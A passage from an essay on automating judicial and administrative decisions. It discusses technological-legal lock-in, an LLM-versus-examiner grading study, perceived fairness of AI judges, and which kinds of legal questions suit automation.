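A partnership can be worse than either partner alone. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, doubts that pairing humans with AI will combine the strengths of both, because people may trust the machine too much or too little, and a badly designed interface can cause new errors. Virginia's nonviolent risk score partly supports this doubt. The score increased punishment for young defendants, and judges' departures from it were harsher for black defendants.

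Her main concern is what she calls technological–legal lock-in. Common-law judges change the law gradually as new cases arise and values change. A rule becomes harder to change once someone has translated it into software, so the law may stagnate even though a human judge still signs each decision.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) illustrates how this could happen with language models. Three trained examiners and 26 language models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. On the contested answers, two examiners took one reading and the third took another. Twenty-two of the models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Three leading models agreed with each other far more than the examiners did (0.77 against 0.36, where 1 is perfect agreement).

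The third examiner may have been wrong, and 15 answers is a small sample. But if such models wrote judges' drafts, a reading held by a third of lawyers might never appear in one, and minority readings sometimes become the law. Software can also speed up legal change, though. If a legislature amends a benefit rule, an agency can update one program faster than it can retrain thousands of officials.

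### What people think is fair

Tasioulas opens his chapter with a passage from Plato's *Laws* contrasting two kinds of doctor. One prescribes without explanation and rushes to the next patient. The other takes the patient "into partnership", learns from him, and prescribes nothing until he consents. Researchers have tested whether people see a similar difference between machines and human judges.

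*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments on how fair people think it is for an AI to judge a case. People generally rated human judges as fairer, but in some circumstances they considered a robot court no less fair than a human one. Giving people a hearing can help narrow the gap, and Henning and Langenbach found in *Bridging the Human–AI Fairness Gap* that giving reasons can too. Crootof cites research by Martin and Waldman in which decisions seemed less legitimate the more an AI was involved, but it mattered far more whether the data had been gathered for the particular decision or compiled by a third party.

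A partnership also narrows the fairness gap. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to evaluate sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who consulted an algorithm and had the final say. The mixed procedure eliminated the gap overall, but it did so even when the human barely scrutinised the recommendation, which is not reassuring. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among some others.

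These participants were judging descriptions, and people might react differently to losing their own case. Still, the finding directly supports Green's claim that oversight can make a tool look acceptable without fixing it. Agencies also have a bad incentive, because nominal human involvement costs much less than meaningful involvement and may satisfy the public almost as well.

### Routine entitlements with clear rules

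The case for full automation is strongest where the rule is clear, the facts are already on record and nobody disputes them. If a pension depends only on age and years of contributions, having an official retype the figures causes delay and occasional errors. The official has little to interpret, so Morison and Harkens's doubts about machines as judges barely apply.

Opponents of automation can reply that rules that seem clear turn out to be ambiguous when someone has to program them. Crootof describes an exercise in which different groups of programmers had to automate enforcement of New York speed limits. They would have had to decide, for example, whether to fine a driver for going one mile an hour over the limit for two seconds. Supporters of automation can answer that officials face the same question and answer it differently for different drivers, whereas a court can review the choice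 written into a program once for everyone.

That answer is convincing if the agency publishes the rule as programmed and lets people dispute the facts before a human. An agency could also automate only decisions in the person's favour. It would then make some mistaken payments, but those are easier to correct than a wrongful refusal that leaves someone unable to pay the rent.

### Predictions that someone can check

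Bail decisions are harder to classify. When the only legal question is whether a defendant will miss court or reoffend before trial, a judge who skims a report may have little to add. Most of the judges in Angelova's study made the results worse. If a court has tested a tool on its own defendants and the tool clearly does better than the judges, letting them override it freely means jailing some people for no benefit.

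However, the tool doesn't determine how much risk justifies detention. If a court detains everyone above a 40% risk, whoever chose 40% made a judgment about liberty and public safety. Full automation would move that judgment to the people who set the threshold. This may be an improvement if a legislature sets the threshold openly, but probably isn't if a software company does.

Supporters of gatekeeping would add that records often measure arrests rather than crimes. A tool that accurately predicts arrests could therefore detain more people from heavily policed neighbourhoods. Judges read the same arrest records, as a supporter of automation could reply, but that is a reason to restrict what both judges and tools may use. Dane County's results also show that courts can't assume a tool that works well in one place will work well in another. Until a court has tested its tool locally, it is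 safer to keep judges in charge, and if the test goes badly, the court should drop the tool.

### Blame, credibility and need

Full automation is hardest to justify when someone must decide how much a burglar is to blame, whether an asylum applicant is telling the truth, or whether a disabled man needs help at night. No later event will settle these questions, so nobody can check the machine's answers against outcomes, as they could for bail. A model that applies rules strictly and ignores sympathetic facts can also get the law wrong in these decisions. An appeal judge should usually ignore whether she likes the defendant, but the law often makes remorse and hardship relevant at sentencing.

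Supporters of automation would reply that humans handle these questions badly, and many do. Two judges may believe the same asylum applicant to different degrees, and one may mistake nerves for lying. If nobody can say which judge is right, it seems odd to insist that humans are better. With a consistent machine, the outcome would at least not depend on which judge an applicant gets.

Consistency is worth less when nobody can show that the shared answer is right. If one judge wrongly disbelieves hesitant applicants, other judges may not, and an appeal may correct her, but if one model makes that error in every case, every hesitant applicant loses. Posner said in his lecture that he would still want a human to decide an evenly balanced case, "so we can argue about it", even if the decision came down to the flip of a coin. A person who loses her liberty that way might prefer a fixed rule, but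 she can at least ask a judge to explain the decision and then challenge the explanation.

For these questions, an agency should first consider whether software is worth using. A search tool that finds the hospital letter may be worth using. A credibility score probably isn't, since nobody can check it and officials may still treat it as evidence.

Many cases contain all of these kinds of question. In the disability claim, software can count the missed appointments and might predict whether the woman will attend the next one, but someone has to judge whether she had a good reason for missing the last two. An agency that wants to automate the whole claim could easily manipulate the sorting by defining a good reason as a hospital letter uploaded within 14 days. The question would then have a clear rule and a recorded fact, but a woman still in hospital on the fifteenth day would lose her benefit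 without anyone judging her reason.
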